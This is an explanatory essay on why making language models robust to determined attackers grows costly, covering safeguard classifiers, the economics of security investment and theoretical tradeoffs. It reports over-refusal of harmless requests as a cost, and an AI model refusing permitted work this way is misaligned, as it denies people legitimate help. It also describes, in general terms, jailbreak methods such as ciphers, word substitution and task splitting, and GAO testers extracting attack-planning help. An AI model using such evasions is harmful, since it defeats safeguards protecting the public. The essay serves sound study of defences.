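# The rising cost of making language models robust to determined attackers

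## Two standards of robustness and the claim about cost

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to these models as chatbots and within other software, and they forbid certain uses, such as help with biological weapons or hacking. Safeguards are the measures that enforce these bans, and robustness is how well they hold up. Consumer-grade robustness means that ordinary users rarely meet harmful output or needless refusals. Adversarial-grade robustness means that the safeguards hold against skilled people trying to get around them. A chatbot can meet the consumer standard but fall far short of the adversarial one. One explanation for this gap is that each further improvement costs a company more and earns it less.

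### How companies protect a chatbot

Protection starts in training. A model that has only learned to predict text from a huge collection of documents has broad abilities and no built-in tendency to refuse requests, so developers train it further. They show it dangerous requests paired with refusals, and they reward the answers that human raters, or another model working from written principles, prefer. This refusal training stops someone who asks outright for bomb-making instructions. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, points out that the underlying ability remains. A model that refuses a direct request may comply when someone rephrases it, splits it into steps or sets it in another context. Where customers can train the model further themselves, a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo the refusals. Developers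 fix these weaknesses as they find them, but a model with many such fixes may start refusing legitimate medical questions.

A developer could instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training documents. But the biology behind vaccine research overlaps with the biology of dangerous pathogens, and the Forum judges that removing all such material would make the model far less useful for science, medicine and security work. Models can also piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless information.

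Most companies therefore add safeguard classifiers, which flag harmful exchanges and can block them. A safeguard classifier is either a separate system or a detector that reads the model's internal state. An input classifier checks the user's message, and an output classifier checks the reply as the model produces it and can cut it off partway. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes training both kinds on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The list permits recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Instead of refusing a flagged request, the company can give the model extra instructions to steer its answer, or it can use a fallback, which means handing the request to a less capable model.

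Classifiers catch many disguised requests that refusal training misses, because a dangerous reply is still recognisable however odd the question was. But attackers can evade classifiers too. In a public contest that Anthropic ran against its classifiers in February 2025, the most successful entrants used ciphers to get replies past the output classifier, or replaced suspicious words with harmless ones. People can also break a harmful task into harmless-looking steps and spread these over several accounts. Every check also takes computing power and time, whether or not the traffic is harmful.

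Other safeguards work after a conversation ends. Companies keep logs and search them for patterns. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company summarizes individual conversations and then examines the summaries for each account, which exposes misuse that shows only in aggregate, such as an automated influence campaign. Human reviewers can settle ambiguous cases, but slowly. Reviewing logs helps a company find where its classifiers are failing, but it somewhat reduces users' privacy and cannot undo an answer that someone has already received.

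The same weakness limits account bans. A ban interrupts a person who needs many sessions and makes repeat offences more work, at least if the company can also stop the offender from registering again. It may come too late to stop someone who needs only one good answer. When the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditing agency of Congress, covertly tested four chatbots in spring 2026, one company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

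Defence in depth means stacking imperfect safeguards. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, only 1% of attacks pass both. That independence is fragile because an attacker looks for prompts that beat both layers at once, and a single such prompt makes the 1% irrelevant.

### Terms for what goes wrong

The vocabulary is easier to learn from a harmless example, such as a homework helper for schoolchildren that its maker has set up to explain methods and never give finished answers.

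A **jailbreak** is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, a pupil asks the helper for a short play in which a teacher reads out the solution to exercise 4, and the helper includes the solution in the play. A **universal jailbreak** works across a whole class of forbidden requests, as when the pupil also gets the French translation and the answers to the geography quiz by asking for the same kind of play.

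Researchers define a "universal" jailbreak differently. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of four flagship models by the research organisation FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal when it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one domain of misuse, such as chemical weapons. Anthropic's bounty programme for outside testers required a single jailbreak to extract detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The Forum's draft rating scale of November 2026 grades scope from zero, for a jailbreak that works on one specific action or target, to three, for one that works across at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack (Tom's Hardware, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). A company's report that it found no universal jailbreak may therefore be a strong result or a fairly weak one, depending on the definition.

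The **attack success rate** is the share of attack attempts in a test that obtain the forbidden output. If pupils make 200 attempts on the helper and get 30 finished answers, the rate is 15%. This rate describes only those 200 attempts, and cleverer pupils would produce a different one.

**Over-refusal** means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, as when a pupil who has already solved exercise 4 asks whether 42 is right and the helper declines to discuss answers. The **false positive rate** is the share of harmless requests that a safeguard wrongly flags. If it flags 8 out of 1,000 honest questions, the rate is 0.8%. Because harmful requests are rare, most flags can be mistakes even when the rate is low. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% flags about a hundred harmless requests for every harmful one it catches.

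### The average and the worst case

Consumer-grade robustness is an average. For each request x, let f(x) be 1 if the system produces harmful output or refuses needlessly, and 0 if it behaves properly. The consumer failure rate is the mean of f(x) over the requests that ordinary people send, so common requests affect it far more than very unusual ones. For adversarial-grade robustness, let h(x) be 1 if prompt x obtains forbidden output, and 0 otherwise. This standard depends on the maximum of h(x) over all the prompts an attacker could write, which is 1 if even one prompt works.

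Suppose the homework helper receives a million requests a day and handles 999,000 of them properly, for a score of 99.9%, but any request in Morse code gets past every safeguard. Ordinary pupils write in Morse perhaps once in ten million requests, so the flaw barely changes the score. A pupil who discovers it writes in Morse every time and gets every answer. The safeguards then work 0% of the time for that pupil, and for the whole class once the pupil shares the trick.

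The effort needed to find a working disguise can be measured in tries. Suppose the pupil knows nothing about Morse and tries disguises that each have an independent 1% chance of working. The chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 99.3% for 500 tries. If the maker improves the safeguards tenfold, so that each disguise works only 0.1% of the time, 500 tries succeed with a probability of 39%, and it takes 5,000 to get back to 99.3%. Searching ten times as long may defeat a bored pupil but barely inconvenience one who has written a script to do it, and pupils who never try a disguise notice no difference. Real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from failures, which shortens the search, but a hundred disguises may all fail for the same reason, which lengthens it.

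In practice, testers measure adversarial robustness by degree, in attempts, hours or money. Timm and colleagues estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search and found that it differed more than a hundredfold between leading models. For the two most resistant models, the estimate is only a lower bound because the search found no universal jailbreak. The search also excluded attacks that adapt to the model's replies.

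The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety start-up Gray Swan, gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For requests about chemical weapons, its reports of November 2026 put that chance at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts are independent, a 1.4% chance per attempt grows to about 50% over fifty attempts. Independence is my assumption, not Gray Swan's finding, but a rising risk is consistent with the tracker's results, which showed chemical and biological safeguards weakening under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

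The GAO test shows the same contrast in products that millions of people use. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, the investigators' prompts triggered safeguards on all four platforms (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok). The investigators then applied common bypass techniques and obtained usable attack-planning information from each platform in under 12 hours. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) notes that GAO acknowledged it had run too few trials for statistical significance and could not rank the platforms. GAO also did not compare the platforms with an ordinary web search, and some of the output contained errors, including inaccurate maps. The test is still good evidence for the narrower point that safeguards can block a first request but fail when the user persists.

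IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI answered by replaying the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra model, which generally refused more of them. A replay tests whether an old attack still works, but doesn't measure how long it would take to find a new one.

Evaluators have begun to score the two standards separately. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines four public tests with one that checks whether models still refuse when common adversarial techniques are used. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) builds on a paired method for measuring what its developers call the "Resilience Gap" under attack. In a paper summarised in Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic has argued that refusal rates on single prompts may reveal little about how a model behaves as a conversation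 develops.

### The claim and its three parts

The strongest form of the claim is that, past the level users notice, each further gain in robustness costs the firm more than the last in refused harmless requests, computing, delay and lost ability, and earns it less. On this view, a firm that weighs the cost against the return will knowingly stop short of adversarial-grade robustness.

Refusals are the easiest way to see why each gain in robustness might require blocking more harmless requests than the last. A classifier can't cleanly separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so companies give it a safety margin, deliberately setting it to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones pass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes an unusually wide margin for Claude Fable 5, which the company chose knowing that the extra refusals would frustrate users.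 To use invented figures, the first widening of a margin might stop 50 harmful requests and block 100 harmless ones. The next might stop only 5 harmful requests and block 1,000 harmless ones, because harmful requests are scarcer among those it newly covers.

The claim bundles three propositions that need different evidence, and any one of them could be false while the others hold.

- **Costs rise.** This is a technical matter, open to experiment and partly to proof. The Forum comes close to asserting it when it describes an "inherent tradeoff" between catching bad behaviour and avoiding false positives. A tradeoff alone does not establish that each step costs more than the one before.
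- **Private returns fall.** "Private" means returns to the firm. A user who never attacks the model cannot tell whether a jailbreak takes 500 tries or 5,000, and the victims of a successful attack may never have been customers. Returns could jump again, however, if governments or courts make the firm answer for a breach.
- **Firms therefore stop.** This concerns conduct and motive. Weak safeguards can also come from inattention, a shortage of specialists or a rushed release, and from outside these look much like a calculated decision.

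The last proposition is the hardest to test. Timm and colleagues argue that developers could prevent the failures they found by adopting publicly described methods that competitors already run in production. This implies that some firms' safeguards fall well short of what is technically available, which is as consistent with neglect as with the economic claim. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. If so, the relevant evidence about incentives is the gap between the safeguards a firm deploys and those it could deploy, rather than how far its product falls short of perfect robustness.

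### Costs that better methods could remove

How long the claim stays true depends on whether the main costs are intrinsic, meaning that no method could remove them, or method-dependent, meaning that they come from current techniques and fall as those techniques improve. If they are intrinsic, a firm that stops improving robustness at some level today has reason to stop at about the same level in ten years. If they are method-dependent, the firm has reason to make its models more robust as research advances, even when customers care no more about attackers than before.

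The amount of computing needed seems to depend on the method. An early prototype of Anthropic's classifiers withstood thousands of hours of attack but refused too many harmless queries and needed too much computing to be practical. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports using 40 times less computing than a baseline classifier, with refusals on 0.05% of production traffic. The trade-off the Forum calls "inherent" applies to any given classifier, since a stricter setting catches more harm but also wrongly flags more harmless requests. But a better classifier can improve on both counts at once, and the Forum itself recommends research on how to do this.

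Dual-use requests, which have the same wording whether the purpose is legitimate or harmful, are the best candidate for an intrinsic cost. A security professional testing a client's network and a criminal breaking into it may both ask for code that exploits the same flaw. If their wording is identical, a classifier that has only the words must allow both requests or refuse both, however good it becomes.

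Even here the cost may come from the safeguard's lack of information. Anthropic writes in its account of Fable 5's cyber safeguards that legitimate work in such cases differs from harmful work in who is doing it and under what authorisation. The company expects to block high-risk security tasks until it has better controls for admitting known users. Trusted access, which means lighter safeguards for users whose identity and purpose have passed a check, supplies some of the missing information. But it requires the company to verify people and watch for misuse of their accounts, and legitimate researchers whom the company cannot verify are still refused.

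## The economic argument for stopping early

A company deciding how far to protect a chatbot has to compare the cost of protection with the share of the harm from misuse that the company itself would otherwise pay for.

### The firm's choice

Let r stand for robustness, counted upwards from the consumer grade. The firm picks the r that minimises

C(r) + s·H(r).

C, the yearly cost of defence, covers staff, computing and the business the firm loses by refusing harmless requests. H is the expected yearly harm from misuse, which is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. The firm bears a share s of H, for instance through lawsuits or fines.

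If C climbs more and more steeply as r rises, and H falls more and more gently, the total is lowest where its slope is zero:

C′(r*) = −s·H′(r*).

The left side is the cost of a little more robustness. The right side is the firm's share of the harm that this extra robustness would prevent. For society the same condition applies with s = 1, because society bears all of the harm. This assumes that C is also the cost to society, which is only roughly right, because a customer who moves to a rival is a loss to the firm alone, and a user who gets a needless refusal may lose more than the firm does.

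In the following invented example, each level of robustness halves the harm and costs twice as much to add as the level before it. All figures are in millions of dollars a year.

| Level r | Cost of defence C | Harm H | Firm's total if s = 0.05 | Firm's total if s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 640 | 32 | 640 |
| 1 | 6 | 320 | **22** | 326 |
| 2 | 18 | 160 | 26 | 178 |
| 3 | 42 | 80 | 46 | **122** |
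| 4 | 90 | 40 | 92 | 130 |

A firm that bears 5% of the harm stops at level 1, because level 2 would cost it another $12 million and reduce its share of the harm by only $8 million, though total harm would fall by $160 million. A firm that bears all the harm stops at level 3, because level 4 would cost another $48 million and prevent only $40 million of harm. At level 3, $80 million of harm a year still remains. Stopping at level 1 instead of level 3 saves the firm $36 million on defence but leaves an extra $240 million of harm.

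If r can take any value, the same curves are C = 6(2ʳ − 1) and H = 640/2ʳ, and the stopping condition becomes 4ʳ = 640s/6. In this formula, s and the price of defence matter only through their ratio, so making defence twenty times cheaper raises the r at which the firm stops by as much as raising s from 0.05 to 1. If the costs depend on the method used, better techniques could have the same effect as a strict liability law, at least with curves like these. The real curves are unknown, although a classifier's trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms determines part of C.

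### A few dozen attackers among 100 million sessions

Refusals can make up a large part of C because a safeguard has to check everybody to catch a few people. For a chatbot with 100 million sessions a day, each extra 0.1 percentage point of false positives disturbs 100,000 harmless sessions, while there may be a few dozen serious attackers. If a stricter setting adds 0.1 percentage point and stops all 40 of 40 attackers, it disturbs 2,500 harmless sessions for each attacker it stops. If it stops only four of them, it disturbs 25,000 for each.

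That ratio alone doesn't determine whether the stricter setting is worthwhile. Suppose a disturbed session costs the firm 5 cents on average, because most users rephrase the question and carry on. The 100,000 sessions then cost $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million a year. Suppose also that the stricter setting removes a 1% yearly chance of an attack that does $1 billion of damage. That prevents $10 million of expected harm a year, so society gains from the change. But a firm with s = 0.05 saves only $500,000 of its own expected losses, less than the $1.8 million cost, so it doesn't adopt the stricter setting. If a disturbed session costs $1 instead, the stricter setting costs $36.5 million a year, which is more than the expected harm it prevents, so society loses too.

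An average cost per session also doesn't show which users are refused. False positives fall mostly on people whose legitimate work resembles misuse, such as biologists and security testers, and a firm may lose these customers after repeated refusals. The cost to the firm therefore depends as much on how users react to refusals as on how many there are.

The number of refused sessions depends on the method. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% of production traffic, which would be about 50,000 sessions a day on this chatbot if each request is counted as a session. An increase of 0.1 percentage points in the refusal rate would affect twice as many.

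### The Gordon–Loeb model

Economists have studied a similar decision for firms protecting information such as customer lists and accounts. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) asked how much a firm should spend on protecting one set of information. If a breach would cost the firm λ and the probability of an attempt is t, the potential loss is L = tλ. The vulnerability v is the probability that an attempt succeeds when the firm spends nothing extra, so the expected loss without extra spending is vL. Spending z dollars lowers the probability of success from v to S(z, v).

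The model rests on three formal assumptions about S:

- Information that is already invulnerable stays so: S(z, 0) = 0.
- Spending nothing changes nothing: S(0, v) = v.
- Every dollar lowers the probability of a breach, but by less than the dollar before it. Enough spending brings the probability as close to zero as the firm likes, though never all the way.

Gordon and Loeb also assume a single threat, a single period and a firm that cares only about average outcomes. The firm can make attacks less likely to succeed but can't make them rarer. It then maximises

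[v − S(z, v)]·L − z,

and it stops when one more dollar would prevent exactly one dollar of expected loss. This is the same stopping rule as before. Spending z corresponds to C, and S·L corresponds to s·H, because L counts only the firm's own losses.

The best-known result is a ceiling. For two families of functions S, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend is always less than 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%. One of these families is S = v^(αz+1), where α measures how productive the spending is, and here the proof takes only a few lines. Write k for −α·ln v, so that S = v·e^(−kz). The stopping rule becomes kvL·e^(−kz) = 1, which gives z* = ln(kvL)/k. Dividing by the expected loss, and writing x for kvL, gives

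z*/(vL) = ln(x)/x.

This fraction reaches its maximum of 1/e when x = e. Here x is the expected loss that the first dollar of spending prevents, so a firm should spend nothing if x is 1 or less.

The ceiling limits spending, but a firm can spend little and still be well protected. At x = 100, protection is cheap, so the firm spends under 5% of the expected loss and removes 99% of the risk. At x = e, it spends the full 37% and still has 37% of the risk. For the other family, S = v/(αz+1)^β, Gordon and Loeb give an example in which the expected loss is $400,000 and the best amount to spend is $100,000, a quarter of the loss. By their formula, an attack would then still have a 50% chance of succeeding. The model therefore supports the idea that a sensible firm may stop well short of full protection, but only where further protection is expensive relative to the loss.

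Protecting very vulnerable information is sometimes not worth the money. Gordon and Loeb model the probability of a breach as S = v^(αz+1), where v is the probability without added security and z is the amount spent. With a potential loss of $400,000 and α = 0.00001, they find that the firm should spend nothing if v is below about 0.1 or above about 0.7. At high v, spending barely reduces the chance of a breach. They give the example of a firm trying to keep the planned sale of a business unit secret when the news could leak from many places. A chatbot that can be fooled by any of thousands of disguised requests may be in the same position, since blocking a few of them achieves little.

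The 37% figure does not hold in general. *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (Willemson, 2006) credits Kjell Hausken with the first counterexamples. Hausken dropped the assumption of steadily diminishing returns and used other curves, including an S-shaped logistic one, which Willemson considers a large departure from the original model. Willemson's own counterexample stays much closer to it. He starts from S = v(1 − z/b)^k, where spending b removes the threat completely, and then adjusts the tail of the curve to meet Gordon and Loeb's conditions.

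With k just above 2, optimal spending can come close to 50% of the expected loss. If the expected loss and b are both $100 million, for example, the firm should spend about $50 million, which cuts the chance of a breach to roughly a quarter of its original level. Willemson then drops the technical condition that the second derivative of S be continuous and lets k approach 1. The curve becomes almost a straight line, so each dollar reduces the risk by nearly as much as the one before, and optimal spending can approach 100% of the expected loss. He sees no reason to think that either of Gordon and Loeb's families describes a real case, and he names finding realistic functions as the main task for later work.

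Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national or public assets, because a decision-maker facing such a loss would not consider averages alone. This rules out the misuse that worries AI companies most, such as help with biological weapons. Even for smaller harms, their assumption that the probability of attack is fixed is doubtful for chatbots, because stronger safeguards may persuade some people not to try.

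The 2002 model also leaves out harm to anyone but the firm. Gordon and Loeb later extended it with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou to include that harm. If a breach costs outsiders E on top of the firm's loss L, the best spending for society comes from the same calculation with L + E in place of L. Where the 1/e ceiling holds, it then applies to v(L + E). If the firm bears 5% of the total loss, it will spend at most 37% of that 5%, or about 1.8% of the total expected loss, while the best amount for society could be as high as 37% of the total.

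### Who pays for a breach

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. The US Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) warns that externalities may lead to "rational underinvestment" in cybersecurity. "Rational" here means best for the firm's own finances. In the table above, a firm with s = 0.05 does best to stop at level 1, but that leaves society $204 million a year worse off than level 3 would.

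*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) compares how countries handled disputed cash machine withdrawals. In the United States, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, so the banks grew careless and eventually faced epidemics of fraud. American banks suffered much less fraud, and they spent less on security but spent it more effectively. Liability seems to have made the banks use their security budgets better, an effect that an economic model counting only dollars would not capture.

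Anderson also cites the economist Hal Varian on attacks that flood a website with traffic from hijacked computers. Varian observed that people may gladly pay $100 for software that protects their own computer, but are unlikely to pay even $1 to stop others from using that computer to attack Amazon. Chatbot users similarly have little reason to pay for protection against a stranger's jailbreak.

In software markets, delay and inconvenience add to the cost of security. Anderson argues that the first product to attract many users tends to keep them, so shipping early and repairing later is "perfectly rational behaviour". Strict access controls would also have made Windows harder to write programs for, and Microsoft needed programmers to write them. Similarly, over-refusal blocks legitimate requests from businesses that build products on a language model, which makes a rival's model more attractive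 to them.

In *Managing Online Security Risks*, Varian proposed assigning legal liability to whoever can best manage the risk. Insurers could then develop expertise in the risk and sell it to their clients, though he expected this to take a long time. In the terms used here, liability raises s. In *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, Farrow and Szanton (2016) examined legal cases to gauge roughly how much harm falls on outsiders and how much of that harm the law already makes firms bear.

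One company's safeguards may also prevent less harm than they appear to, because attackers can use another company's model. If five companies sell models that could help with the same crime, and four have excellent safeguards, the criminal will use the fifth. Economists call this a weakest-link problem because the least careful party sets the level of protection for everyone. Further work by the other four companies would not prevent the crime.

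Farrow and Szanton include this diversion of attacks in their extensions of the Gordon–Loeb model. Diversion complicates the idea of s as a simple share of the harm. A firm that drives an attacker to a rival avoids its own part of the blame, even though the total harm stays the same. It may therefore have a private reason to spend more on safeguards than they are worth to society, whereas the usual worry is that firms spend too little. Diversion matters less for a company whose model has dangerous abilities that no other model can match, because the attacker has no equally good alternative.

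### When partial protection buys little

In the table, the first improvements prevented the most harm, but later ones can prevent more against a persistent attacker. Suppose each improvement makes a random disguise ten times less likely to work, and an attacker has a script that tries 10,000 disguises. After n improvements, a single try succeeds with probability 10⁻ⁿ. If the tries are independent, the attacker's chance of at least one success is still 99.995% after three improvements, then falls to 63% after four, 9.5% after five, and about 1% after six. The first three improvements barely reduce the attacker's chance of success and the next two provide most of the reduction, so a graph of harm prevented against the number of improvements is S-shaped.

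Suppose a successful attacker would do $1 billion of harm a year, of which the firm bears 5%, or $50 million. If each improvement costs $6 million, five of them cost $30 million and reduce the firm's expected share of the harm to about $5 million. The total of $35 million is less than the $50 million the firm would bear by doing nothing, so it makes the improvements and removes about 90% of the expected harm, despite bearing only 5% of it. If each improvement costs $12 million, the five cost $60 million and the firm does nothing. Stopping after two or three improvements is not the firm's best choice at any price.

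The condition C′ = −s·H′ is unreliable when returns have this shape because it covers only the next small step, and the firm has to compare total costs and benefits. A manager who approves improvements one at a time will see three in a row cost $6 million each with no visible effect, and may give up just before the programme starts to produce returns.

Anderson describes a related difficulty in ordinary software. He imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find, on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours, ten thousand times as long, finds about 10,000, but the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is only about 1%. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, ten times what his own inputs yield, but the corrected figures strengthen his point.)

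He also suggests two solutions. One repair may remove a whole class of bugs, as when a new compiler, which turns source code into a working program, prevents a common type of memory error. Or developers can make the security-critical part of the program small enough to check thoroughly. An output classifier is a partial equivalent for chatbots, because it checks the reply instead of trying to recognize the many ways to disguise the question. Such a method can take a firm across the flat part of the S in one step.

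Whether returns are S-shaped depends on which attackers would cause most of the harm. If people who make ten, a hundred, a thousand and ten thousand tries each cause equal harm as a group, each tenfold improvement in robustness stops roughly one more group, and the harm falls steadily. Returns are S-shaped when most of the harm would come from the most persistent attackers, which seems more plausible for weapons of mass destruction than for casual fraud.

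S-shaped returns might also help explain the wide differences in robustness that Timm and colleagues found between leading models, whose makers sell to similar customers under similar laws. When returns are S-shaped, a small difference in s or in the price of defence can lead one firm to defend its model almost fully and another to do almost nothing. Neglect is the other possible explanation.

### What can raise the firm's share

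The security engineer Earl Boebert, quoted at the start of the *Economics* chapter in Anderson's textbook, was sure that "market forces are never going to provide" high-assurance software. The economic model supports a less absolute conclusion, because losses to outsiders can also lead to losses for the firm. After a breach, a large business customer may cancel its contract, a government may order a product off the market, or the company may have to postpone the launch of its next language model.

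Such losses may not be proportional to the harm done. Suppose the firm in the table faces a one-in-ten chance each year, at level 1, of a suspension that would cost it $1 billion, and each further level halves this chance. The expected cost of suspension is then $100 million at level 1, $50 million at level 2 and $25 million at level 3. With this cost included, a firm with s = 0.05 does best at level 3, the same level that a firm bearing all the harm would choose in the original table, which includes no risk of suspension. The threat is real, since Claude Fable 5 was suspended in June 2026. But it gives a firm reason to add safeguards only if the firm believes they would make a suspension less likely.

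According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), firms tend to invest too little in safety in highly competitive markets with high fixed costs, low costs per additional customer and strong network effects (where a product becomes more valuable as more people use it). Uncertainty about future harm also discourages investment, because the cost of prevention is immediate. But releasing a risky model could damage a company's reputation and its users' trust, and over the long run this may create a stronger incentive to invest in safety than short-term competition suggests. The report drew on economic theory and evidence from other industries, because direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking when it appeared in January 2025.

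*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) has since given a formal model of one way that harm can affect an AI company even when nobody holds it liable. A provider sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, and the provider bears none of the harm directly. The provider still has a reason to pay for safety training, because the agencies will pay more for access to a safer model.

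Tsoy writes each agency's cost per unit of output as a + b/n^β. Here n is the effective amount of safety training, b is the cost of the errors that training can reduce, β is how quickly training reduces them, and a is all other costs. The formula is mathematically identical to one of Gordon and Loeb's families, so it has the same diminishing returns. The provider and each agency bargain over the access fee, so the provider receives only part of the value its training creates.

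The shortfall can be large. Under a subscription fee, when the agencies also do some safety training, Tsoy's formulas put the provider's investment at φ^(1/(1−ρ)) times the amount that would maximise the industry's total profit. Here φ is the provider's bargaining power, and ρ measures how well its training carries over to the agencies' tasks. If both are 0.5, the provider invests a quarter of the ideal amount. The agencies make up the difference, so the final product is equally safe but costs more to produce. Competition generally leads the agencies to invest more than would be best for the industry, because a firm with lower costs can take business from its rivals.

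This is a good reason not to assume that s is close to zero for a company with many business customers, but a much weaker reason to expect robustness to determined attackers. Accidents in Tsoy's model grow in proportion to the amount of text the agencies process, so the model describes average behaviour and contains no attacker looking for the worst case. Tsoy also assumes that more safety training never makes a language model less useful, which removes the main tradeoff at issue here, and sets catastrophic risks aside. A travel agency has little reason to pay more for a chatbot because it is harder for criminals to use against strangers.

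Regulation can directly raise the firm's incentive to invest in safety, but economists disagree about how reliably it does so. Laufer and colleagues, in a 2025 model that Tsoy discusses, consider one provider and one business and find that weak safety rules can make the overall level of safety lower. Tsoy models competition and bargaining in more detail and finds that a minimum standard never lowers overall safety and that fines for accidents raise it. But both measures reduce profits, and Tsoy finds that an overly strict standard could slow the adoption of language models or drive the provider out of the market.

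## Mathematical results on whether robustness must cost something

The firm in the economic model stops improving robustness early because each further gain costs it more than the one before. A short calculation shows why each gain also adds more refusals of harmless requests than the last, and how much a better classifier can reduce them. Theorems about classifiers and language models help distinguish unavoidable drawbacks from those that depend on the method.

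### Two bell curves

Suppose a safeguard classifier gives each request a suspicion score and blocks every request that scores above a threshold. Harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones score d. The scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so a larger d means a better classifier.

To catch a given share of the harmful requests, the company sets the threshold at t = d − z, where z is 1.64 for 95%, 2.33 for 99% and 3.09 for 99.9%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that score above t.

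| Harmful requests caught | False positive rate at d = 4 | False positive rate at d = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.9% | 0.04% |
| 99% | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| 99.9% | 18% | 2.8% |

The ratio of the two curves' heights at the threshold, e^(d(d/2 − t)), is the rise in the false positive rate per unit rise in the share of harmful requests caught, for a small change in the threshold. At d = 4, a classifier that already catches 95% of harmful requests adds about 0.24 percentage points of false positives for each extra point of harmful requests it catches. The increase is 3.7 points when it catches 99%, and 78 points when it catches 99.9%. At d = 5, the corresponding increases are 0.014, 0.42 and 19 points.

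Lowering the refusal threshold, like widening a safety margin, reaches requests that are less likely to be harmful, so blocking each additional harmful request means refusing more harmless ones. This is true of any classifier that ranks requests correctly by how likely they are to be harmful, so it doesn't depend on the bell shape. For refusals, then, this worsening trade-off is close to a theorem, as long as the company keeps the same classifier.

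A better classifier catches more harmful requests at any given rate of false alarms. At d = 5, the company can catch 99.9% of harmful requests with fewer false alarms than it had when catching 99% at d = 4.

The curves also assume that the scores of harmful requests are fixed, but an attacker can reword a request to lower its score. If a classifier with d = 5 catches 99% of ordinary harmful requests, it catches only 91% of those that an attacker has moved one standard deviation towards the harmless curve, and 63% of those moved two. Catching 99% of the requests moved one standard deviation raises the false positive rate from 0.4% to 4.7%. Robustness to determined attackers therefore depends on how far they can lower the score and still get a useful answer.

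### Requests with identical wording

An attacker making a dual-use request doesn't need to alter it, because a classifier that sees only the text can't distinguish a criminal from a security tester. Suppose 990 testers and 10 criminals all send the same request. A classifier that blocks every request refuses 99 testers for each criminal it stops. If it blocks a random half, it refuses 495 testers and stops five criminals on average, and those five can ask again.

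A weaker form of the same limit applies when the wording of harmful and harmless requests overlaps only partly. For any filter that judges text alone, the share of harmful requests it blocks minus the share of harmless requests it blocks can't exceed the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of texts. This distance is 0 if every text is equally common in both groups, and 1 if the groups have no text in common.

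Suppose 2% of harmful requests have the same wording as 0.3% of harmless ones, and a classifier judges all other requests perfectly. It can catch 98% of harmful requests without refusing any harmless ones. To catch 99%, it must refuse 0.15% of harmless requests, and to catch them all it must refuse 0.3%. On a chatbot with 100 million sessions a day, that would be about 300,000 sessions. These figures are invented, but with any real overlap, catching more than a certain share of harmful requests requires a minimum rate of mistaken refusals that no text classifier can reduce.

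Trusted access lowers this floor. If 95% of the testers can prove their occupation and one criminal in ten can forge the proof, a company that admits only people with proof refuses about 50 testers and lets one criminal through. The original floor is therefore a limit on judging requests by their text, not on preventing misuse in general.

### Image classifiers that are accurate or robust

Much of the theory of robustness comes from research on image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows. An attacker can often make one misclassify an image by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers therefore distinguish standard accuracy, the share of ordinary images the program classifies correctly, from robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each image within set limits. Training for robustness usually lowers standard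 accuracy.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that this loss can be unavoidable. In their invented task, a classifier must decide whether an example's label is +1 or −1. It has one strong clue, which matches the label 95% of the time, and a great many weak clues, each of which is almost pure noise but leans slightly towards the right answer.

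For example, a classifier might average 10,000 weak clues, each with a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1. The average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it points the right way about 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every clue by 0.06 in the opposite direction, which is tiny compared with the noise, makes the average point the wrong way just as often, and the classifier's accuracy falls from nearly 100% to below 1%.

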